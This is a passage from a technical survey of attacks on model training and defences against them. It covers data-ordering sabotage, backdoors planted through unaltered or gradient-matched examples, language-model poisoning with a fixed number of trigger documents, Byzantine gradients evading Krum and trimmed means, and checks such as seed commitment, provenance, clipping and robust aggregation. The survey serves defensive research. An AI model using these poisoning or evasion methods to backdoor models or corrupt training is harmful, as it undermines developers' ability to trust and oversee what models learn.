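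Language models also often see a text only once. A developer who denies using a text will hand over a trace that omits it, so the verifier doesn't know which step to check. If one step in 100,000 is forged and the verifier checks 1,000 at random, there is a 1% chance of including the forged one. To be sure the text wasn't used, the verifier has to recompute every step, which takes about as much compute as the original training. The checkpoints also take a lot of storage. For a model with one billion parameters, the parameters and Adam's two running averages take 12 GB per checkpoint, or 1.2 million GB for 100,000 steps. Saving every hundredth step reduces this to 12,000 GB, but then each check covers 100 steps, over which rounding errors accumulate.

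It is also unknown how Adam affects forging, since the tests used plain SGD. Adam divides by typical gradient size, which could enlarge a forger's error on parameters with small gradients, but it would also enlarge the rounding errors from honest training there.

The input embedding table may help the verifier detect a forged batch. Under plain SGD, in a model where this table is separate from the output layer, a token's row changes only if that token is in the batch. If the disputed text contains a rare name, the forged batch must contain it too, or it won't explain the change in that name's row. Adam makes this harder to see because its running averages keep changing a row for many steps after the token appeared, but a verifier who has those averages can subtract their effect. Whether the test still works with bfloat16 rounding and batches of millions of tokens is an open question that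 would be fairly easy to investigate.

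## Corrupting training through the choice and order of data

Someone who controls the data supply during training can pick data that will produce the update they want, even if the training code is correct. A developer who forges a training record does the reverse, looking for a batch that explains an update already made. Batches with the same average gradient move the parameters in the same way, whether they contain random samples, selected genuine examples or doctored ones.

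A training pipeline's exposure depends on which part of the data supply an attacker can reach. An attacker inside the pipeline, for instance in the storage system, can reorder the data without altering it, while an outside supplier can usually change only the content.

### Why the order of batches matters

Take two batches whose gradients at parameters x are u(x) and v(x). After a step on the first batch, the parameters are x − ηu(x), and the trainer computes the second gradient there instead of at x. To first order, the second gradient has changed by −ηH_v u(x), where H_v is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the second batch. The two steps together lead to

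x − η(u + v) + η² H_v u

with u, v and H_v taken at the starting point. In the reverse order, the last term is η² H_u v. The first-order part is the same both ways, so the difference comes from the curvature of the loss.

Suppose there is one parameter, x, and the gradients are x − 1 and 4(x + 1), with curvatures of 1 and 4. Training starts at x = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1.

```
x - 1 first:      0  →   0.1  →  -0.34
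4(x + 1) first:   0  →  -0.4  →  -0.26
```

The first-order part puts the parameter at −0.3 under both orderings. The second-order term is 0.01 × 4 × (−1) = −0.04 for the first ordering and 0.01 × 1 × 4 = 0.04 for the second. If the trainer repeats the first ordering indefinitely, the parameter settles at about −0.74 after each pair of steps. With the second ordering, it settles at about −0.57. The average loss is lowest at −0.6. With a learning rate of 0.01, the parameter settles at −0.61 and −0.60 respectively, so the ordering matters much less when the learning rate is small.

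One pass through the data, or epoch, contains a term like this for every pair of batches. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which make 1,563 batches of 32 and 1.2 million pairs of batches. In a random order, either batch of a pair is equally likely to come first, so the differences tend to cancel, but a deliberate order can make them add up.

### Sabotage by reordering

In 2021, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues turned this into an attack in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. Their attacker sits between the stored data and the model, for example in the disk, the file system, the sampling code or the software that loads batches in advance. For a large model, different organisations may run these parts. The attacker sees the data pass through but needs no access to the model or prior knowledge of the dataset.

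Finding the order with the largest second-order term would take too much computation, so the attacker uses the loss as a rough guide. Badly predicted examples usually have large gradients. The attacker estimates the losses with a surrogate, a smaller model that it trains on the same batches. It leaves the first epoch unchanged while it collects the data, then sorts by loss, either in one direction or alternating between high and low. It can sort whole batches without changing their contents, or regroup the individual examples into new batches.

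The table gives the range of test accuracy, in percent, across the four sorting rules with batches of 32. AGNews is a dataset of news articles to classify by topic. "Stored" means the attacker kept replaying the data from the first epoch, and "fresh" means it sorted newly drawn data each time.

| What the attacker changed | CIFAR-10 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5 | 90.9 |
| Order of whole batches, stored | 78.2–79.7 | 90.4–91.8 |
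| Order of whole batches, fresh | 89.4–90.3 | 90.1–91.0 |
| Grouping of examples, stored | 26.1–31.0 | 56.5–89.2 |
| Grouping of examples, fresh | 10.6–35.2 | 49.7–88.5 |

Regrouping examples into new batches is a stronger attack than reordering existing batches. If the losses of individual examples have a standard deviation of 1, the average losses of random batches of 32 have a standard deviation of only about 0.18, so an attacker who can only reorder batches has little variation to exploit. An attacker who can regroup examples can fill one batch with the hardest and another with the easiest.

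The 26.1% accuracy comes from the model's best epoch, which was the first, before the attack began. In almost all later epochs the model did little better than random guessing, so 26.1% understates the damage. But the image classifier was trained with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default, and order matters more at high learning rates. Shumailov and colleagues found that the attack needs a sufficiently high learning rate.

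Most of the 12-point drop from reordering whole batches probably came from repeating identical images. Replaying stored batches froze the random crops and rotations that normally vary the images from one epoch to the next, and with fresh batches, reordering caused a drop of only 0.2 to 1.1 points. A run that replayed stored batches in random order would show how much of the drop comes from repetition. On AGNews, reordering whole batches had almost no effect either way, while regrouping caused drops of 25 to 34 points under three of the four sorting rules. Each figure comes from a single run, and the text results varied by up to 15 points between runs.

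A brief attack can also do lasting harm. When the attacker sorted whole batches from low to high loss during only the tenth epoch, accuracy was still 3 points lower at epoch 100. The most damaging version filled every batch with images of a single class.

A trainer will notice a model that guesses at random, so regrouping mainly wastes time and computation. The replay attack would be harder to recognise because its effect looks like ordinary overfitting. Training accuracy rose from 95.5% to over 99% while test accuracy fell.

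### Backdoors from unaltered examples

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. The usual way to create one is to add the trigger to some training images and label them all as the class the attacker wants. In the attack by Shumailov and colleagues, the attacker instead computes the gradient that such images would produce, then searches the genuine training data for images whose average gradient is similar. Data forging uses the same search to match a different gradient. Training on the selected images teaches the model to respond to the trigger, even though none of them contains it.

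When the attacker had access to the model, the attack caused 91% of test images with the trigger to be classified as the chosen class. When the attacker had no access and used a surrogate model, the rate was 68%. With altered images and labels, it was over 99%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 80%, the same as without an attack, so a normal test would not reveal the backdoor.

The 91% and 68% figures come from different batch sizes, 32 and 128, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of model access. With batches of 32, the attack reached 91% with access and 56% without it. With batches of 128, it reached 69% with access and 68% without it. The results also varied a lot between target classes, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 points in these tests.

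The success rates depended even more on the trigger. The figures above are for a pattern that covers the whole image. With nine white lines across the top, the success rate was 22% to 34% with access to the model and 16% to 18% without, compared with about 10% by chance. Shumailov and colleagues explain that the attack mostly controls what the model predicts when it is already making a mistake, so it works best with a trigger that makes the image very unlike the training data.

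This attack needs more control than reordering does. The attacker has to choose which examples enter a batch, so some examples appear more often than they should.

### Later work on ordering

Later studies support the idea that order matters, but none reports damage close to that from regrouping on CIFAR-10. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, gave the attacker full access to a small digit classifier. The attacker chose which 100 of the 60,000 MNIST images came first, aiming to make the network's units output zero and stop learning. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% in normal training. Each figure comes from one run, and placing 50 images did less harm than placing 20, so chance may account for much of the difference.

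*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) took 50 trained models and trained each for one more epoch with the data in a chosen order. The mix of data in the most recent updates was enough to shift accuracy between groups of people. An attacker could therefore make a model less accurate for one group by controlling only the order of data at the end of training, even if every example appeared exactly once. This may be the more realistic concern for a trainer, since overall accuracy could look normal.

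Two studies suggest limits to what an attacker can achieve by reordering data. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concluded that reordering was unlikely to lead training to the exact parameters of someone else's model. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analysed two algorithms when an adversary chooses the permutation of the examples. Under the assumptions of the theory, they still converge, and the error eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square of the number of epochs. The analysis also supports Shumailov and colleagues' finding that an adversarial order can slow training.

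None of these studies tested an ordering attack on the pretraining of a large language model. Such pretraining uses learning rates much lower than 0.1, which should help the defender, but the runs are also much longer.

### Gradient matching

A data supplier who can't choose the order can still change the examples. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack meant to make a model misclassify one target image, for example to classify an otter as a dog. The simplest way would be to add the otter to the training set with the label "dog", but a person checking the data would notice. The attacker instead slightly changes the pixels of correctly labelled pictures of dogs, aiming to make their combined gradient point in the same direction as the gradient of the otter labelled "dog".

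According to the first-order formula given at the start, a step on a poisoned image lowers the loss on the otter with the wrong label. Ordinary images tend to raise that loss. If 99 clean images in a batch of 100 each have an inner product of −0.1 with the target's gradient, the one poisoned image needs an inner product above 9.9 to outweigh them. Geiping and colleagues use the cosine as their objective because gradient norms change too much during training to be matched throughout. They compute the alignment on a single trained model and hope that it carries over to the parameters of a new one. It did in their tests, where the average cosine between the training batches and the target's gradient stayed positive throughout training with the poisons and was negative without them.

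The attacker in this study knows the architecture of the victim's model but not its starting parameters, the order of the batches or the random changes to the images. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, altering 0.05% of the training images by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels made a newly trained ResNet-18 misclassify the target 80% of the time. This success rate is rough because the tests used about ten targets. Preparing the altered images took less than four hours on one GPU.

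Success depends strongly on the victim's model. The next figures are for CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images altered by the same amount.

| Poisons prepared on | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Six models, two of each type | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Keeping the architecture secret therefore helps only if the attacker has not prepared for several architectures. Similarly, random crops and flips cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5% when the attacker had ignored them, but the rate was 91% when the attacker had allowed for them. Geiping and colleagues also tried Google's Cloud AutoML, a service whose models they could not inspect, using changes four times as large. For a single target, the wrong label was the top prediction in one run out of five and among the top five predictions in every run.

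Filters that look for outliers did little better than guessing, because the poisoned images were distributed like clean ones. Private training, whose clipping and noise limit each example's effect, brought the attack's success rate below 15% only when it also reduced accuracy by more than 20 points.

Li, Qiu and colleagues used gradient matching to damage a whole model. Adding 200 poisons (synthetic digits, all with the same label) to the 60,000 MNIST images lowered accuracy from about 96% to between 86% and 88% in most runs, even though the trainer shuffled the data. In their tests, the content of the data did far more harm than its order. The drop in accuracy is close to one digit's share of the test set, so the model may simply have stopped recognising one digit. Oddly, adding 2,000 poisons spread over all ten labels left the final accuracy almost unchanged.

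### Poisoned text

Gradient matching is harder with text because tokens can't change by small amounts. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) managed it for language models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, though its aim was to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and a random secret response, keeps the pair out of the data, and adds texts whose gradients align with the pair's gradient.

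Poisons making up less than 0.005% of the tokens were enough for the model to learn the secret tokens. The test counts how often the secret tokens are among the model's 20 most likely predictions, which happens by chance about once in 2,500 tokens. For the largest model, the probability of matching so well by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵, and scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The method worked across model sizes, but the owner needs to know the victim's tokeniser, the rule that splits text into tokens. The poisons read like garbled text, and a standard quality classifier flagged every one, so a trainer who filters carefully would have removed them. Still, the result means that a model may have learned a forbidden phrase even if a search of its training data doesn't find it.

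Most poisoning of language models doesn't need gradients. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added training documents in which a trigger phrase comes before random text, so that the model would produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In every model, 250 documents created the backdoor, but 100 did not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

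The percentage of bad data is therefore a misleading measure of exposure. A likely reason for the result is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poisoned samples. In a separate test, however, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

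Souly and colleagues also varied how the poisoned samples were spread over the batches, which is the closest thing here to a test of data order on a language model. This made little difference, except that the attacker needed more poisoned samples when many were packed into each batch. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data for the attack to work. If so, ordinary shuffling suits this attacker fairly well, because it spreads the poisoned samples out.

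General damage does depend on the percentage of corrupted data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models with different shares of corrupted tokens and measured perplexity on clean text, where higher perplexity means worse prediction. Perplexity increased as a power law in the share of corrupted tokens. Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2, so a tenth of the corrupted tokens would do a hundredth of the harm. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and stage of training. Their proposed mechanism gives exponents below 2, which would mean that small amounts of bad data do more harm than the simple theory predicts. Extrapolating from small or heavily poisoned models is therefore risky.

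### Checking how the batches were drawn

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. Most training software doesn't check this. Three checks follow fairly directly from how the attacks work, though their performance in practice is mostly unmeasured.

The first is to commit to a random seed. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the dataset and of the seed that will determine every batch. Anyone who later receives both can recompute which examples should have been in each batch. This rules out sorting and regrouping, provided that the model actually received those batches. A dishonest developer could try many seeds before committing, but it would take about 2.5 million attempts to get two chosen CIFAR-10 images into the last batch of an epoch. Combining the seed with a public random number drawn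 after the dataset is fixed prevents this. Random crops, dropout and other random steps need to use the same seed.

A committed seed does not verify that the model receives the examples the sampler requests. A compromised disk can return image 7 when the sampler requests image 12. The second check is therefore to have the program that computes the loss log a hash of each example it receives. At 32 bytes per hash, the log for 100 epochs of CIFAR-10 takes 160 MB. Comparing the log with the order generated from the seed exposes any substitution. Even without the seed, counting how often each example appears would reveal the backdoor attack, but the count must be exact because ten batches of 32 add only 320 appearances to the 50,000 in one epoch. Counting does not detect sorting or regrouping, since both use every example once. The log is also only as trustworthy as the program that writes it,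 and a dishonest developer can falsify it like any other training record.

A customer who outsources training can have the steps recomputed elsewhere, much as a verifier does with an execution trace. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) takes this approach. Recomputation would not expose poisoned examples in the dataset, since both runs would learn the same backdoor.

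The third check examines the losses within each batch. It needs no commitment and can run during training. Suppose individual losses average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The mean loss of a random batch of 32 then has a standard deviation of 0.14. If a batch contained only hard examples with losses around 3, its mean loss would be 18 standard deviations too high, and its losses would vary less than those of a random batch. A batch from a single class is as easy to spot, because the chance of drawing 32 CIFAR-10 images of one class at random is about 10⁻³¹.

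Sorting whole batches leaves each batch looking normal, so the test has to examine their order. A steady rise or fall in loss within an epoch reveals the simple orders. The loss should be measured with a fixed copy of the model, since it also falls as the model learns. The alternating orders have no overall trend, but in parts of the epoch neighbouring batches differ more than expected.

This test would probably miss the backdoor attack. The attacker finds batches by searching through random ones, so honest sampling could have produced any of them, and an auditor could tell that it didn't only by checking the seed. Many trainers also group texts of similar length or save the best data for the end. In those cases, the test has to compare each batch with what the declared rule would produce, and an attacker who can influence the rule may be able to corrupt training while following it.

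### Checking where the data came from

Poisoned content passes all three checks. Witches' Brew and the 250-document attack both worked with honestly shuffled data, so the defence has to start before sampling, with a record of where each example came from, when the developer collected it and who could have changed it. A hash taken at collection shows whether an example changed afterwards. A cap on the number of documents from any one source makes it harder for a single supplier to reach 250.

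A provenance record for web text needs more than the name of the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. Souly and colleagues needed a far smaller share for their backdoors. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines another route, in which outsiders inject text into other people's web pages, and traces that text through crawling, extraction and filtering to measure whether it ends up in the training data. A record that lists only the domain would attribute the injected text to the site's owner. An attacker can also stay below any per-site cap by spreading documents over many sites.

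Checking the provenance of data needs to be combined with some inspection of its content. A quality filter caught the garbled poisons of Bouaziz and colleagues, and might well catch the random text in Souly and colleagues' documents. A backdoor that teaches fluent but false statements would be harder to filter, as would the altered images in Witches' Brew, which have correct labels and can come from a supplier with a good record.

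Provenance is more useful once something has gone wrong. Suppose a model labels one otter a dog. An investigator can rank the training images by the inner product of their gradients with the gradient of the otter labelled "dog", as in the earlier case of the dangerous medical answer. Poisons made by gradient matching should rank high, because the attacker designed them to align with that gradient. If 30 of the top 100 images come from a contractor who supplied 0.1% of the data, that is strong evidence, since fewer than one would be expected by chance. The investigator has to know the target first, which for a backdoor means knowing the trigger.

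## Falsified gradients and the limits placed on any one example

Someone who supplies poisoned data can produce only gradients that some actual example yields, whereas a worker in distributed training can send the server any numbers. Computer scientists call such a worker Byzantine, meaning that it may fail in arbitrary ways. It need not be malicious, since a stalled program or a faulty chip can also send nonsense.

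Suppose a model has one parameter and three workers report gradients of 1, 1.2 and −100, the last of which is falsified. The first two average 1.1. Averaging all three gives −32.6, so the parameter moves the wrong way and about 30 times too far. The median is 1, close to the correct average. Clipping each gradient to a norm of at most 2 limits the damage by turning −100 into −2. The average is then 0.07, so the parameter moves in the right direction, but only 6% as far as it should.

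*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no fixed weighted sum of the reports tolerates even one Byzantine worker. If two honest reports add up to 2.2 and a third, Byzantine worker wants an average of −5, it reports −17.2. With different weights, it can still force the result to −5 by reporting a different number.

### What clipping guarantees

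Suppose m of the B examples in a batch are corrupted, and compare the result with a batch in which those m examples were honest. After clipping, every gradient has norm at most C, so swapping one for another changes the sum by at most 2C. With m swaps, the mean therefore moves by at most

2mC / B

In the example above, this is 2 × 1 × 2 / 3 = 1.33. If the third worker had honestly reported 1.1, the mean would have been 1.1 instead of 0.07, a difference of 1.03.

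The bound holds for any gradients, including ones that no data could produce. But the honest mean may be small. If every gradient has norm C and the mean cosine is 0.018, as between text prompts in the Gemma-4 study, the honest mean has a norm of about 0.13C in a large batch. Corrupted examples whose gradients all point the opposite way would cancel it once they made up about 12% of the batch, and a backdoor may need far fewer. Lowering C would not help, because the honest gradients would shrink by the same factor.

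Per-sample clipping also requires an honest party to apply it. A Byzantine worker won't clip its own examples, so the server has to clip each worker's report, and m and B then count workers. An honest report is an average of many gradients that partly cancel. At the same cosine, averaging 1,000 examples of norm C gives a report with norm 0.14C, while a false report can have norm C, about seven times as much. The server should therefore set a lower limit for reports than workers use for examples.

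*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) clips each report's distance from a reference point, such as the previous step's result, instead of its distance from zero. If the reference is 1 and the limit is 0.5, the three reports differ from the reference by 0, 0.2 and −101. Clipping turns the last difference into −0.5, so the average difference is −0.1 and the result is 0.9. The paper combined this with worker momentum, in which each worker reports a running average of its gradients, and found that the pair consistently outperformed the other defences it tested. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) got around this defence with an attack that exploits the reference point, which the server broadcasts to every worker, and proposed an improved defence.

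### Whether an attacker needs false gradients

A server could require participants to submit data instead of gradients. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some settings this would barely reduce an attacker's power. The paper studies personalised federated learning, in which each user trains a local model and a penalty keeps the local models close to a shared global one. Each user reports the gradient of its penalty with respect to the global model. If the penalty is the squared distance between the local and global models, this gradient is proportional to their difference.

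The proof turns false reports into data in two steps. Suppose a user's false reports converge to a constant pull that holds the global model at some target. Some local model would exert the same pull with truthful reports, so the user can substitute that model for the false reports. The user then labels many inputs according to that model, and ordinary training on them recovers it as closely as desired. For example, suppose the global model is the average of three local models, and the two from honest users stay near 1 and 1.2. A local model of −17.2 brings the average to −5, just as a false gradient of −17.2 did earlier.

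The theorem assumes a constant learning rate and convex losses, whose local minima are all global. It also assumes that the false reports converge and that users who supply enough honest data get the model they want. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this last property for linear and logistic regression. Deep networks generally lack it, partly because swapping two units changes the parameters without changing the function. The theory can still apply to the last layer if the trainer freezes the others.

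In a test with a linear classifier, ten honest users shared 60,000 MNIST digits, and the attacker wanted the model to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack succeeded with only 2,000 crafted examples. These had pixel values outside the valid range, and a version with valid values needed many more examples. The corresponding gradient attack failed when the penalty was the plain distance instead of its square. With that penalty, a local model pulls with the same strength however far away it is, which limits each user's influence much as clipping does.

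Because of this equivalence, the limits on defences against false gradients also apply to defences against poisoned data. No algorithm can tolerate dishonest users if they make up half or more of all users. With 10 dishonest users out of 100, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 11% of the largest distance between honest users' models. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) concludes that, at least in this convex setting, securing training against poisoned data is as hard as securing the aggregation of gradients.

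### Turning malicious gradients into images

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested whether the same conversion works on neural networks. The method starts with a malicious gradient and searches for images whose gradients come close to it, much as a privacy attack searches for the image that produced an observed gradient. A good match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values to adjust and the network has many more parameters.

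In three of four runs with plain SGD and averaging, poisoned images making up 1% of each batch reduced a small convolutional network's accuracy to about that of random guessing. The poisoned images had valid pixel values but did not have to look like real photographs. The attack was weaker when they had to stay close to real ones.

The attacker in these tests knows the optimiser, the aggregation rule and the model's parameters at every step. It has its own data from the same source as the training set, and it adds newly made images to every batch, although it can't see the other examples there. The 1% figure is therefore evidence of what data can do in the worst case, but we can infer little from it about the risk from an ordinary supplier, who has none of this access during training.

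The attack also failed to make the model useless when the trainer used Adam. With 20% of each batch poisoned, the best validation accuracy was still about 62%, compared with 67% without poisoning, but reaching it took 22 passes through the data instead of 4. A vision transformer, also trained with Adam, was harder to damage than the convolutional network. Sending false gradients directly did more damage, reducing the convolutional network to 10% accuracy even with Adam and a 1% share.

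### How false gradients differ from bad data

*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) compares false gradients with poisoned data when the server uses a robust rule. For a broad class of losses, the lowest error that any gradient-based method can guarantee on the honest workers' objective is of the same order under either threat. A server designed to withstand false gradients therefore loses little in worst-case error compared with one designed to withstand only bad data.

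Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) write in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that the result doesn't carry over to performance on new data. They also note that the 2022 equivalence covers only plain averaging. They analyze stability, meaning how much the loss on any example can change when one honest training example replaces another. A model that depends heavily on single examples may fit its training data and still do badly on new data.

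If f of n workers are dishonest, poisoned data add instability in proportion to f / (n − f). For false gradients, the corresponding lower bound is proportional to √(f / (n − 2f)) when at least a third of the workers are dishonest. With 7 of 15 workers dishonest, these expressions are 0.88 and 2.6, ignoring constant factors. The gap arises because a Byzantine worker, which can send false gradients, can watch training and respond to a tiny change with a huge one. A poisoner must choose its data in advance, and it still sends the gradient of the real loss on those data. In a simulation of a simple constructed problem with 15 workers, false gradients did more harm than poisoned data for every number of dishonest workers from 1 to 7.

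Boudou and colleagues therefore see a use for zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that each gradient comes from data the worker committed to beforehand. Such a proof prevents false gradients but leaves the worker free to commit to poisoned data, so the server still needs a robust rule.

### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme reports. The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. The trimmed mean discards a set number of the largest and smallest values, then averages the rest.

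Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that selects one whole report. With n workers, of which up to f may be Byzantine, Krum scores each report by the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others and picks the one with the lowest score. It ignores more distant reports because otherwise one Byzantine worker could send an extreme vector that shifts the average of all reports, and a second could get its own report selected by placing it at the shifted average. MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring reports.

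Krum needs at least 2f + 3 workers, or five for f = 1. Suppose five workers report 0.9, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and −100. The average of the four honest reports is 1.15.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | −19.08 |
| Average after clipping at 2 | 0.52 |
| Median | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 1.03 |
| Krum | 1 |
| MultiKrum, averaging the four lowest scores | 1.15 |

In Krum, the two nearest neighbours of the report of 1 are at distances of 0.1 and 0.2, so its score is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The report of −100 scores above 20,000.

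Krum compares every pair of reports, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 workers and 8.4 million for the examples in a batch of 4,096. But the trainer can compute the squared distance between two gradients without materialising either one, because it equals the sum of their squared norms minus twice their inner product. For g_1 and g_2 in the running example, it is 45 + 8 + 12 = 65. The median and trimmed mean, by contrast, require every entry of every gradient. Boudou and colleagues analyse a rule with stronger guarantees, which averages the n − f reports that vary least in any direction. Finding them by brute force would mean checking 17 trillion groups for 100 workers with 10 to exclude.

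The proof for Krum requires honest workers to report similar gradients. With 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the total variance of an honest worker's gradient must be less than about 1/91 of the squared norm of the true gradient. Each worker would therefore need a batch about 91 times the gradient noise scale, or 91,000 examples for a noise scale of 1,000. Krum may still work when this condition isn't met, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

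*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness with a single coefficient, the largest possible squared distance between a rule's result and the honest mean, divided by the variance of the honest reports. No rule's coefficient can be below f / (n − 2f), which is 0.125 for 10 Byzantine workers out of 100. For the same numbers, the paper's formulas put Krum's coefficient between 1.2 and 6.6, and MultiKrum's, when it averages 90 reports, between 0.5 and 2.6. The upper limit for Krum is only slightly better than the 6.75 that follows from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). The result for MultiKrum is more useful, because practitioners already preferred that rule and nobody had proved it robust.

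Even a coefficient of 0.5 allows an error of 0.7 times the typical distance between an honest report and the mean. If the honest reports vary a lot, that error may be larger than the mean.

### Attacks hidden in normal variation

*Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which the median is an honest worker's gradient but still moves the parameter the wrong way. Three honest workers report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine workers report −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which has the opposite sign from the honest mean.

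The false reports don't have to be extreme either. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that small, coordinated deviations, well within the variation among honest workers, can get past Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, which combines the two. With 20% of workers corrupt, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model fell by 50%. The same approach could insert backdoors with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. The attacker needed only the data of the workers it controlled, which was enough to estimate how much the other workers' reports varied.

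Such deviations are hard to detect by distance in high dimensions. Honest gradients contain independent noise in millions of entries, so each is far from the honest mean and even further from the other honest gradients. A false gradient with a small error in every entry and no random noise can be closer to the honest gradients than they are to one another, and Krum may then select it. Checking entries separately can miss a large total error because, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out, a vector can be small in every coordinate and still have a large norm. For example, an error of 0.001 in each of a billion entries has a norm of about 32.

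Falsified gradients are harder to disguise when honest workers' gradients vary less, which is one reason to use worker momentum. If a worker's gradients varied independently from step to step around a fixed mean, a running average that gives each new gradient a weight of 10% would reduce their standard deviation by a factor of about 4.4. Larger batches also reduce the variation but need more computation.

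Bouaziz and colleagues tested MultiKrum, set to allow for 10% malicious reports, against an attacker that knew the rule and adjusted its deviations to do the most harm. The model still reached about 63% validation accuracy when 5% of the reports were false gradients that reversed the honest direction, but only 15% when the same share were small deviations adjusted to the rule. Poisoned images that imitated those deviations also did severe damage at 5%, and MultiKrum accepted 91% of them.

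These tests used small image models. The 2026 results of Bareilles and colleagues improve the worst-case guarantees, but they don't measure how well MultiKrum would protect a large language model against an adaptive attacker. Before relying on a rule, a trainer should therefore test it against attacks designed for it, including attacks that use only valid data.

### Honest data that look wrong

Suppose nine hospitals report a gradient of 1 and a children's hospital reports −5. The average is 0.4, but the median and Krum both return 1. Under either rule, the model learns nothing about this parameter from the children's hospital, and the result would be the same if its report were fraudulent.

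In their 2022 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues object that discarding outliers can amount to ignoring a minority. This matters most where there is no agreed right answer, as in content moderation, because an attacker can claim that its data express a sincere opinion. Better algorithms can't remove the problem entirely. The 2024 analysis finds a minimum error proportional to

(f / n) × (variance between honest workers' gradients)

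so doubling the typical difference between honest workers makes the minimum four times as large. Robust aggregation is therefore best suited to a data centre where the trainer shuffles the data before dividing it among machines. It is a poor fit for hospitals with very different patients, unless the server compares hospitals of the same type or someone investigates the reports that the rule excludes.

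Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum of the reports, so that it can't reconstruct patient data from one hospital's gradient. But the server then can't compute a median or run Krum, because both require the individual reports. The workers instead have to prove that each report is within the clipping limit without revealing it.

### Clipping and noise against poisoned examples

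When the trainer computes the gradients, per-sample clipping gives the bound of 2mC/B for poisoned data too. It prevents a few examples with huge gradients from dominating an update, and with ghost norms it adds little overhead. An attacker can respond by adding more examples whose gradients stay below the limit. Clipping also reduces the influence of honest examples that are rare or difficult.

DP-SGD adds noise, and its privacy guarantee also limits what poisoned examples can do. If training is ε-private, adding k examples can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε), ignoring δ. Suppose a model trained on clean data would make a particular mistake with probability 0.1%. At ε = 1, one poisoned example can raise this to at most 0.27%, and five to at most 15%. With seven, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, but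 it is of no use against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments.

DP-SGD can still reduce an attack's success where its guarantee no longer offers protection, but accuracy drops sharply, as in the tests of Witches' Brew. A trainer who wants protection against poisoning but doesn't need privacy could clip without adding noise. This keeps the 2mC/B bound and avoids the accuracy lost to noise, but it no longer bounds the probability that an attack succeeds.

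### Removing examples by their gradients

A trainer can also remove examples whose gradients stand apart, such as those with a large norm or far from the others. This works best against attacks that don't disguise their gradients. In Bouaziz and colleagues' tests, MultiKrum rejected every image designed to reverse the honest gradient when such images made up 1% of each batch, but it accepted 92% of those designed to imitate small deviations. Most outlier filters also missed the poisons in Witches' Brew.

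Poisoned examples are usually so rare that most of what a filter removes is clean. Suppose a million documents include 250 poisoned ones, and a filter removes the 1% with the most unusual gradients, catching 200 of the 250 along with 9,800 clean documents. The attack would probably fail with the 50 that remain, since even 100 poisoned documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' tests. But because the filter selects for unusual gradients, the clean documents it removes may include much of the text in a rare language or about an uncommon disease.

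Using the filter to choose which examples to inspect is safer. If nobody can inspect some of them, the trainer can train small models with and without those examples and compare accuracy overall and for each affected group.

### Which defence fits which attacker

The table includes the data-order attacks from the previous section because clipping and robust aggregation don't stop an attacker from choosing genuine examples to steer training.

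| Attacker's access | Defences that apply | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
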